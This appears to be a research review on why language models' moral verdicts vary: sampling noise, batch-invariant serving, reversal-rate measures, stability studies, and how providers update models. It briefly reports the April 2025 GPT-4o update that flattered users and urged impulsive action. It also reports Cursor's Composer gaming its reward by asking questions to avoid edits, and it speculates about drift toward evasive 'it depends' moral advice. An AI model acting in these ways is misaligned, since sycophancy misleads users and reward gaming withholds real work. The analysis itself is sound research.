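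*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that repeated batches of tests on insider trading differed by 3 to 10 percentage points at the same temperature, and that lowering the temperature did not reduce the difference. These results may not point to a cause other than sampling, because each batch contained 300 answers. If a model broke the rules about half the time, chance alone would typically put about 7 points between the highest and lowest of six batches.

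Researchers who study moral judgment handle the problem in different ways. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) lists as a limitation that models behind an API can vary even at temperature zero. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), a test of models that judge images along with text, takes one greedy answer per item and treats the results as reproducible. It also uses the same hardware throughout, which removes one source of variation but doesn't by itself keep the batches the same.

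### Making servers repeatable

The most direct remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, but these are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Other developers soon adopted the method. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, added a repeatable mode the same month, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In one test, 50 trials of a single prompt produced 18 different outputs with standard kernels and only one with the repeatable mode. The mode can also repeat sampled answers, because each request can carry its own seed. At that point it did not support mixture-of-experts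 models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or setups with more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

On a shared server, a request for a repeatable answer can also slow down answers for people who didn't ask for one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one such request can force a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the batch's output by 56 percent. The paper proposes generating tokens at full speed, recalculating them in a fixed order, and going back if a token doesn't match. *MarginGate* (2026) saves work by rechecking only the steps where the top two scores are close.

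Another approach leaves the kernels unchanged and keeps the batch's shape constant, padding it if necessary. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that this increased response times by only 5.4 to 6.9 percent in vLLM, another open-source program, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled them. The test used batches of four, far smaller than a busy service would run. *Detent* (2026) keeps several batch-invariant kernels and chooses among them in a way that doesn't depend on the batch, and its title claims close to normal speed.

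Calculating in FP32 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that stores the weights in BF16 but does every calculation in FP32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

Speed is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but users still depend on the provider to adopt one of these methods. Hydari and Iqbal note that people who run their own servers can control some of this variation themselves. In early 2026, *LLM-42* described repeatable generation as used mainly for debugging and verification.

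Answers are also repeatable only while the hardware and software stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may produce different numerical results. If two verdicts on a moral question are almost equally likely, a batch-invariant server would give every user the same verdict until the provider upgraded its hardware, and might then give everyone the opposite one.

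### Training models to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. If a model's two leading scores are rarely close, rounding has fewer chances to swap them. During training they added a penalty whenever the gap between the two scores fell below a chosen margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − gap)

They set m at twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts they had measured, because the leading score might fall by the percentile value while the runner-up's score rose by the same amount.

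With this training method, 38.1 percent of answers differed between running a prompt alone and running it in a batch of 32, compared with 53.8 percent after ordinary training on the same school mathematics problems. Accuracy was also lower, at 33.1 percent compared with 35.9 percent. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer token changes.

The training made near-ties rarer but did not change the rounding. The remaining token changes still typically occurred at a gap of about 0.125, so guaranteeing identical answers would still require the server to recheck near-ties. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming problems. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained only small models, of roughly half a billion parameters or fewer, and some did not benefit.

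Nobody appears to have tried this on moral questions. The penalty widens the lead of whichever token is already ahead, whether or not that token is right, so on a dilemma where the model's answers are almost evenly balanced, it would turn a slight preference into a strong one without any better reason for it.

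## How often models reverse a moral verdict when asked again

Researchers can find out how often a model's two leading verdicts are nearly tied by asking it each moral question repeatedly. However, they summarise the results in different ways, and the same behaviour can look more than twice as inconsistent on one measure as on another.

### Measuring a split

Suppose a model answers "yes" in eight of ten runs of the same prompt. The simplest estimate of its verdict probability for "yes" is 0.8. If that estimate is right, the reversal rate is

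2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

so two people who ask the question have about a one-in-three chance of getting opposite verdicts. The *modal-response frequency*, which is the share of runs that give the most common answer, is 80 percent. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the answer is. With two possible verdicts it runs from 0 bits, when the answer is always the same, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely:

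H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Some researchers instead run each prompt three times and count how often the verdicts are not all the same. For this model, that would happen 48 percent of the time.

| Probability of the more common verdict | Reversal rate | Entropy (bits) | Chance that three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
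| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A researcher could accurately describe the model in the example as 20 percent inconsistent by counting minority answers, 32 percent by counting pairs of answers that disagree, or 48 percent by counting sets of three answers that are not unanimous.

### What ten runs can rule out

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's answer to a single question. If it answers "yes" in eight of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true probability of answering "yes" is about 0.44 to 0.97.

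Even ten identical answers don't show that a model will always give the same verdict. If the model gives the other verdict with probability q, the chance of never seeing it in ten runs is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.26. At one-sided 95 percent confidence, ten identical answers are consistent with a minority verdict that comes up 26 percent of the time, and two runs of such a model would disagree 38 percent of the time. Ruling out a minority verdict that comes up 1 percent of the time would take about 300 identical answers at the same confidence level.

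We can learn almost nothing about how often a model reverses its verdict on one question from three runs, since a verdict with a probability of only 0.37 will still come up three times in a row 5 percent of the time. But three runs on each of several thousand questions can give a precise average reversal rate.

### Everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took the second approach in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post three times, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't give enough information. The researchers also ran 200 of the posts 15 times each and calculated the entropy of the verdicts, dividing it by the maximum for five verdicts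 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Three runs disagreed | Approximate reversal rate | Average entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3% | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4% | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 9% | 0.157 |

The reversal rate is about two-thirds of the three-run figure, because when three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. It would be slightly higher if the three runs often gave three different verdicts, but they rarely did. On the entropy scale, a model that gave one of the five verdicts eight times and another twice would score 0.31. The averages in the table are much lower, but they could reflect slight variation on many posts or a great deal of variation on a few.

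Some changes of verdict matter less than others to the person asking. A model that moves from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still clears that person of blame.

These rates would probably be higher at a higher temperature. The models ran at 0.4 and gave the verdict before explaining it, so the arithmetic for one-word answers roughly applies. If there are only two possible verdicts and the less likely one comes up 5 percent of the time at 0.4, it would come up about 24 percent of the time at 1.

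### Why unstable verdicts also flip under rewording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, alter the posts. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 percent.

In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine worsens her anxiety. Three of the four models found no one at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. All three of those models then blamed him.

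The verdicts that varied most on repetition were also the most likely to flip when the text changed. The researchers measured this variation as the entropy of each dilemma's verdicts across 14 runs, then compared the verdicts on the altered versions with a fifteenth run, so that one odd answer couldn't inflate both figures. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. The predicted chance of a flip was 15 to 25 percent at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55 percent at 0.4.

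According to the researchers, verdicts change because ambiguous cases are open to several plausible judgments, and a change in the text switches the model from one to another. A small change has the most effect when two verdicts are almost equally likely.

Part of the correlation would appear even if changing the text had no effect. When only two verdicts occur, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 66 to 34, so two runs of the unaltered post would disagree about 45 percent of the time, which is in the middle of the range for altered posts. At an entropy of 0.05, repetition alone would reverse the verdict only about 3 percent of the time, or somewhat more if 14 runs missed a rare verdict. The evidence that the changes mattered is therefore clearest on the dilemmas where the model's verdicts seemed most consistent.

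The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that surface edits flip verdicts no more often than repetition does. It compares the 7.5 percent flip rate for surface edits with the 4 to 13 percent of cases in which three runs disagreed. But the researchers counted a flip when one new verdict differed from the majority of three earlier ones, which happens by chance less often than a disagreement among three runs. If GPT-4.1 varies between only two verdicts on each prompt, repetition alone would flip between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of its verdicts, whereas surface edits flipped 7.3 percent. Even trivial edits seem to have had some effect on that model.

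Changing the instructions affected more verdicts than surface edits did. On a sample of unaltered posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5 percent of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent.

### Ratings of responsibility

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at temperature 1. They ran seven of their twelve models both with and without intermediate reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration played a study participant and judged two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their health, for example by smoking. The researchers repeated every condition in ten separate sessions.

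The median configuration gave its own most common rating 63 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the question.

| Question | Scale | Median modal-response frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient responsible for the harmful behaviour? | 5 points | 84% |
| Is the patient responsible for not being selected for the transplant? | 5 points | 68% |
| Is it the patient's own fault that they did not get the kidney? | 7 points | 73% |
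| Was the patient responsible for the harmful behaviour? | 7 points | 63% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with results from yes-or-no questions. A model that answers "yes" six times and "definitely yes" four times on the five-point scale has a modal-response frequency of only 60 percent, even though it never reverses its verdict. A model that splits six to four between "yes" and "no" has the same modal-response frequency but a reversal rate of 48 percent.

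Chance levels also depend on the number of options. Hosseini and colleagues compare their results with 20 percent for five options and 14 percent for seven. In a sample of only ten answers, however, one option will usually lead by luck. If the answers were random, the most common one would make up about 38 percent of the sample on average with five options, and about 62 percent on a yes-or-no question. A figure of 63 percent therefore indicates a strong preference on a seven-point scale but almost none on a yes-or-no question.

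The question about responsibility for the behaviour was asked on both scales, and the median fell from 84 percent on the five-point scale to 63 percent on the seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to the wider choice of ratings. The scenarios also differed, because the seven-point version varied what the patients knew about the health risks.

When the models had to choose who should get the kidney, most configurations answered "decide randomly" in nearly every session, even though their ratings varied. Llama 4 Scout was also consistent, but it almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful behaviour. Repeating the question to only one kind of model would therefore not reveal that the two kinds disagree.

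Each of the ten sessions kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so the same question could follow different text in different sessions. Some of the variation in the ratings may come from these differences rather than from random sampling on identical input.

### Driving dilemmas

With open models, researchers can avoid the sampling error of repeated runs by reading the probability of each answer directly. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, did this with 32 models and 9,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups or, in some versions, a barrier. They started each answer with the word "Case" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. This method measures only immediate one-word answers, and the probabilities might differ if the model reasoned first.

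If p is the probability of the preferred case, their measure of confidence is (2p − 1)². It converts directly into a reversal rate:

reversal rate = (1 − confidence) / 2

For a split of 0.8 to 0.2, the confidence is 0.36 and the reversal rate is again 0.32.

The scenarios covered nine contrasts, such as younger against older people and more against fewer lives. Confidence varied more between models than between contrasts. Most of Google's Gemma models were highly confident on all nine, while Meta's Llama models tended to be less confident. In an earlier survey of human preferences, people strongly favoured saving more lives but were much more divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions.

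Entropy calculated from answers pooled across scenarios can be high even if a model never reverses a verdict. For example, if a model always chooses Case 1 in half of the scenarios and always chooses Case 2 in the rest, its pooled answers are evenly split and have an entropy of 1 bit. Kwon and colleagues therefore distinguish *total entropy*, calculated from the pooled answers, from *conditional entropy*, the average entropy within each scenario. Only conditional entropy indicates how unpredictable a repeated answer would be. The difference between the two, called *mutual information*, measures how much the answer depends on the scenario.

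The researchers also randomly disabled 5 or 10 percent of the links between tokens during the calculation, a technique called dropout. At 10 percent, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but the models' average uncertainty within each scenario (conditional entropy) barely changed. Total entropy and mutual information rose, which means the models' answers came to depend more on the scenario.

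### Do models vary most on ambiguous questions?

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked about each case in six forms, varying the question format and the order of the two options, and sampled several answers to each form at a temperature of 1. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones.

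Some models wavered even on clear cases, either changing their answers when the wording changed or answering inconsistently whatever the wording. In ambiguous cases, some models still had clear preferences, and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude agreed with one another especially strongly.

Scherrer and colleagues measured models' uncertainty within a single question form separately from their consistency across forms. This let them distinguish variation on an unchanged question from sensitivity to wording.

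Scherrer and colleagues used a language model to generate most of their scenarios. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva later found a similar concentration of unstable verdicts in posts that people had written about their own lives. They also showed that repeating a question helps to predict which verdicts will change when the question is reworded. In another later study, Kwon and colleagues found that models facing the same type of dilemma differed greatly in confidence, so the ambiguity of a case can't be the only influence.

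In the kidney study, people disagreed but the models' answers varied little. About 68 percent of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful behaviour, and most of the rest preferred to choose at random. Most model configurations chose the random option nearly every time. A consistent verdict from a model is therefore weak evidence that people would find the question easy.

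### How often people change their answers

People also give different answers when someone repeats a moral question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared every time, with the order of the patients and of their characteristics shuffled. The results cover 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another.

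In the controversial cases, participants departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18 percent of the time, according to the paper's abstract. The averages for individual cases that divided participants were between 10 and 14 percent. In the uncontroversial cases, participants departed from their usual choice 1 percent of the time or less. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment answered each of the six repeated cases the same way every time.

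Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten sessions would have a departure rate of 20 percent on this measure, but a reversal rate of 32 percent. In the larger experiment, allowing for differences between participants, two answers from the same person to a controversial case differed about 20 percent of the time. Models judging Reddit posts had lower rates, between 3 and 9 percent, but the comparison is unfair to the participants because the researchers picked divisive cases for them, while the Reddit posts included many easy ones and the models ran at a low temperature.

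A group can be almost evenly divided although its members rarely change their minds. In one case, 53 percent of all choices favoured one patient and 47 percent the other, yet participants made their own usual choice 86 percent of the time.

Like the models, people varied most on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to characteristics such as years of life gained, and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores in a controversial case, the less stable the choice tended to be. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes.

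The participants may also have changed how they made decisions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models for the same person agreed on about 80 percent of possible cases, compared with about 88 percent for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule. The researchers also mention mood, uncertainty and indifference between the patients as possible causes, but their experiments can't establish which mattered.

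A language model could reverse its moral verdicts as often as people do, but for none of the same reasons. A developer could adjust a model's temperature until its reversal rate matched that of human participants, and the match would not explain why the participants changed their answers.

The order of a person's answers can be better evidence of why they vary than the overall rate. Someone who chooses patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five has probably changed their mind, while someone who alternates unpredictably may be indifferent, but both have a modal-response frequency of 50 percent. Asking the same question twice within a session also helps, because a person's considered view is less likely to change in a few minutes than over several days. The larger experiment and a later kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), both did this.

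If a language model's weights, settings and full input stay fixed, the order of its answers should carry no information, because earlier runs don't affect later ones. The order may matter when repeats are weeks apart, since the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

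## How proprietary models are updated, and what users' inputs contribute

The large general-purpose chatbots almost certainly do not learn from users' messages as they arrive, although people sometimes explain a change of verdict that way. Producing an answer uses the model's weights without changing them. To change them, a company trains a new version, tests it and releases it. Users' conversations and ratings can contribute to that training, but any effect arrives with a later version and reaches everyone who uses it.

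### Context, memory and weights

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he may break a promise to his dying mother, and the answer is no. He replies that keeping the promise would bankrupt his children, and the answer changes to yes. The model calculated the second answer from a longer text that included his objection. Its weights stayed the same, so a stranger who asks the original question a minute later is as likely to get a "no" as the man was.

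If ChatGPT saves a note about a user's children to its memory, the note can change its later answers to that user, but not to anyone else. The user's objection could affect other people's answers only through training, which changes the weights that everyone's answers depend on.

OpenAI puts the controls for memory and training in separate menus, so users can stop OpenAI from training on their chats and still get answers that depend on what ChatGPT has stored about them. While a chat remains temporary, ChatGPT creates no memories from it and OpenAI doesn't use it for training.

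OpenAI's wording may have encouraged the belief that ChatGPT learns as people type. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026), ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations with it unless they opt out. That is true, but a conversation goes through several stages before it can change the model's weights.

### Which conversations OpenAI may use

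By default, OpenAI may train its models on what people write in its services for individuals, such as ChatGPT. Users can opt out for new conversations. But if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training.

OpenAI may train on consumer ChatGPT conversations by default, but it trains on data from its business products and API only if the customer opts in. A researcher who sends 10,000 moral dilemmas through the API therefore contributes nothing to training by default, while a teenager arguing with ChatGPT about eating meat might. Other companies set their own rules.

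OpenAI may not use every conversation it has permission to use. The company says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, but it does not disclose how it selects conversations, what share it uses, or how long they take to affect a released model.

### From a thumbs-down to a new version

A woman might ask ChatGPT whether to report her sister for benefit fraud, dislike the answer and click thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can happen to such ratings.

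OpenAI starts with a model already trained on large text collections. It trains this model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes responses to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the weights change so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

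The woman's thumbs-down could contribute to the last of these signals, along with many other ratings. It carries little information about ethics, because the click doesn't show whether she rejected the verdict or found the answer cold or too long.

OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them into one candidate model, which goes through four kinds of check:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality
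- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judge how the model behaves
- safety tests, some of which can block a release
- a trial in which a small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with other users'

If the results are good enough, OpenAI releases the candidate to everyone. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. If a user gets opposite verdicts five minutes apart, OpenAI could conceivably have released an update in between, but random sampling is a far more likely explanation.

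### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of those five updates, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025, produced a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked ChatGPT every day that week whether to cut off contact with his brother could have received answers from the old model, the new model, the new model with revised instructions, and then an earlier model. The name GPT-4o never changed. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

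The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

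An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If OpenAI adds one new signal with a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the main signal, the totals are

candid: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

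With both new signals, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores 0.72 to the candid answer's 0.64. Tests of either change alone would have found that candid answers still scored higher.

OpenAI's explanation, which it called an "early assessment", is less certain than the rest of its account. The company knew directly what it had changed, when it released the update and how the tests had turned out. To establish that the ratings caused the sycophancy, it would have needed to compare versions of the model trained with and without them, and it reported no such comparison. A few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

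The checks failed in different ways. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model, but this was weak evidence that it was sound, since people may like a model because it flatters them. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results.

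OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to announce even subtle updates. It has since reversed at least one other update. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

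The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that a change in training can alter the personal advice very large numbers of people receive, even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI did not publish a count of moral verdicts before and after the update, so we can't tell from its account how many reversed.

### What companies promise about fixed versions

Developers who use the API can avoid such updates by choosing a snapshot, as long as the company keeps it available. The three companies' guarantees differ somewhat, according to their 2026 documentation.

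| Company | Fixed versions | Names that move | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent | Aliases such as "chat-latest" | At least 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay the same under each model ID | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | A separate schedule for each model ID |
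| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | "Latest" names, with 2 weeks' notice of each switch | At least 2 weeks for previews |

OpenAI's retirement list includes notices up to 10 November 2026. Anthropic's and Google's pages are undated, but Anthropic's mentions Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's reflects its models in mid-2026. OpenAI's promise of consistent behaviour comes from *GPT-5.6 Sol*, where "gpt-5.6-sol" is the snapshot and "gpt-5.6" is an alias for it.

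When a developer repeats a moral question over several months and sees new behaviour under the same Anthropic model ID, the most likely cause, according to Anthropic, is an infrastructure update. With a stable Google model, a change to the weights is also possible, because Google says only that stable models "usually" don't change.

Providers eventually retire their models, which ends any comparison of a model's answers over time. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots in the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less, and its list of shutdowns gives no reason for the shorter period. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, a request to a retired model typically returns an error. Outsiders can then no longer repeat a published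 finding about that model's moral verdicts.

Some researchers can lose access to a model before it is retired. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Google said it would keep serving the models until further notice. A team that had already been testing Gemini 2.5 on moral dilemmas could therefore continue, but a team that hadn't used the models could not check the results.

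People who use the apps have less protection from model changes. When OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Someone who repeated a question in an old conversation would have received an answer from a different model, which had the first model's answer in its input.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

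A company can change a model's answers without any training, most directly by rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model. OpenAI did this on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o episode, and did so again on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.

Routing can send the same question to different models. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that sent sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to models that reason before answering. It then retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations and began routing them to that model instead. A person who asks in despair whether it would be wrong to leave a sick husband might therefore get an answer from a different model than someone who asks calmly. Usage limits can also change which model answers. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit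 for GPT-5.4 Thinking received answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model they could not select themselves.

Safety filters can block an answer or make the system refuse a question, and the company can adjust them without changing the model. If a stricter filter makes the system give fewer verdicts on moral prompts, a tester might wrongly attribute the difference to a change in the model.

Companies also adjust how long a model reasons. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally reduced a third, called Extended. Until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label. OpenAI says it changes the default reasoning times periodically, and they aren't comparable between models.

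Changes in numerical precision are harder for outsiders to track. A company can switch the number format it uses for calculations, and it can also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The latter, called quantization, slightly alters the weights without any training. Anthropic's promise not to change a model's "configuration" may cover such choices, but the company doesn't define the term.

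Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to the API. They included routing errors in up to 16 percent of requests and a fault that inserted stray characters into answers.

Users often can't tell what kind of change a developer has made to a model. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured and its answers to requests for advice clearer and more relevant. It made similar updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March and to GPT-5.5 Instant in May. OpenAI did not disclose for any of these updates whether it had retrained the model or only rewritten its instructions. Either could plausibly affect moral advice.

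Chishti and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed all their checks one day and failed one of them the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Random sampling could also explain the difference, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, too few to rule out occasional failures on the first day. They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily separate the effects of new weights, new safety rules, changes in serving and ordinary randomness.

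### Products that do update weights from live use

A few products come closer to the popular idea of a model that learns from its users. The best-documented ones come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how Cursor trained Tab on these choices.

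In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability a, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

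This method needs data from the current version of the model, because users' choices about an earlier version's suggestions don't directly show how well the new version performs. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect data for the next. Jain called the approach unusual and wrote that most other companies released a new model only every few months.

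*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported in March 2026 that Cursor was using a similar method to update Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code on request. Cursor collected billions of tokens from users' interactions, converted users' reactions into rewards, adjusted all the model's weights and tested the updated model for loss of quality. The cycle took about five hours, so the company could release several versions a day. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

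Someone who asked Composer the same moral question in the morning and in the evening could therefore have received answers from different weights. But Cursor pooled a very large number of interactions for each update, and the weights did not change while a person was typing. Five hours was the shortest interval between updates, and Cursor did not report how often it updated that quickly. These results concern Composer 1.5. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, both built on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It is unclear whether updates every few hours continued into late 2026.

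Smaller companies now sell this kind of training as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, retrains customers' copies of open models on feedback from their daily use. Its customers reportedly include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and company valuation. These are the company's own claims. The updates would affect only that customer's model, not a public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to update their general-purpose chatbots in this way.

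Research systems have gone further, but they are not evidence about deployed products. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a way of moving what a model has learned in use from its input into its weights. A copy of the model with these lessons in its input acts as a teacher. The student gets no lessons, writes its own attempts, and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on them. If the student gives token t the probability s(t) and the teacher gives it u(t), the training reduces

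Σ s(t) × log(s(t) / u(t)), summed over all tokens t

This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. In the earlier example, a similar method could in principle train a model to answer as if the man's objection about his children were already in the conversation, so that his argument also affected the answers other users receive.

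In another experiment, an open model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started again from the original weights, so the improvements didn't accumulate. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

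Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a commentary on more than 20 continual-learning start-ups, says that companies are already adopting systems that store memories or revise their own instructions. Routine updates to the weights, it says, are harder to test, audit and reverse, and it predicts that they will spread first in high-volume work with clear feedback. Programming fits that description because code either passes its tests or fails them.

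Even there, Cursor had trouble with its rewards. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so at one point it avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor changed the reward because this would otherwise have sharply reduced how often Composer edited code. A chatbot that learned continuously from ratings of its moral advice might drift towards "it depends" for the same reason, if readers rated unwelcome verdicts lower than evasive ones. A test suite could not show that the advice had become worse the way it can show that code is broken.

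## How moral answers have changed between versions and under one model name

Researchers can most easily measure a change in a chatbot's moral answers when the company keeps the old version available after releasing a new one, because they can put the same questions to both. A change under one model name is harder to establish, because by the time anyone suspects it, the earlier behaviour can no longer be tested and the only evidence is the answers someone happened to save.

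### Comparing two versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. Both versions of GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them, and 27 percent of the answers differed between March and June.

Some answers would have differed anyway because of random sampling, even at the low temperature of 0.1, so the researchers ran each version twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8 percent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version.

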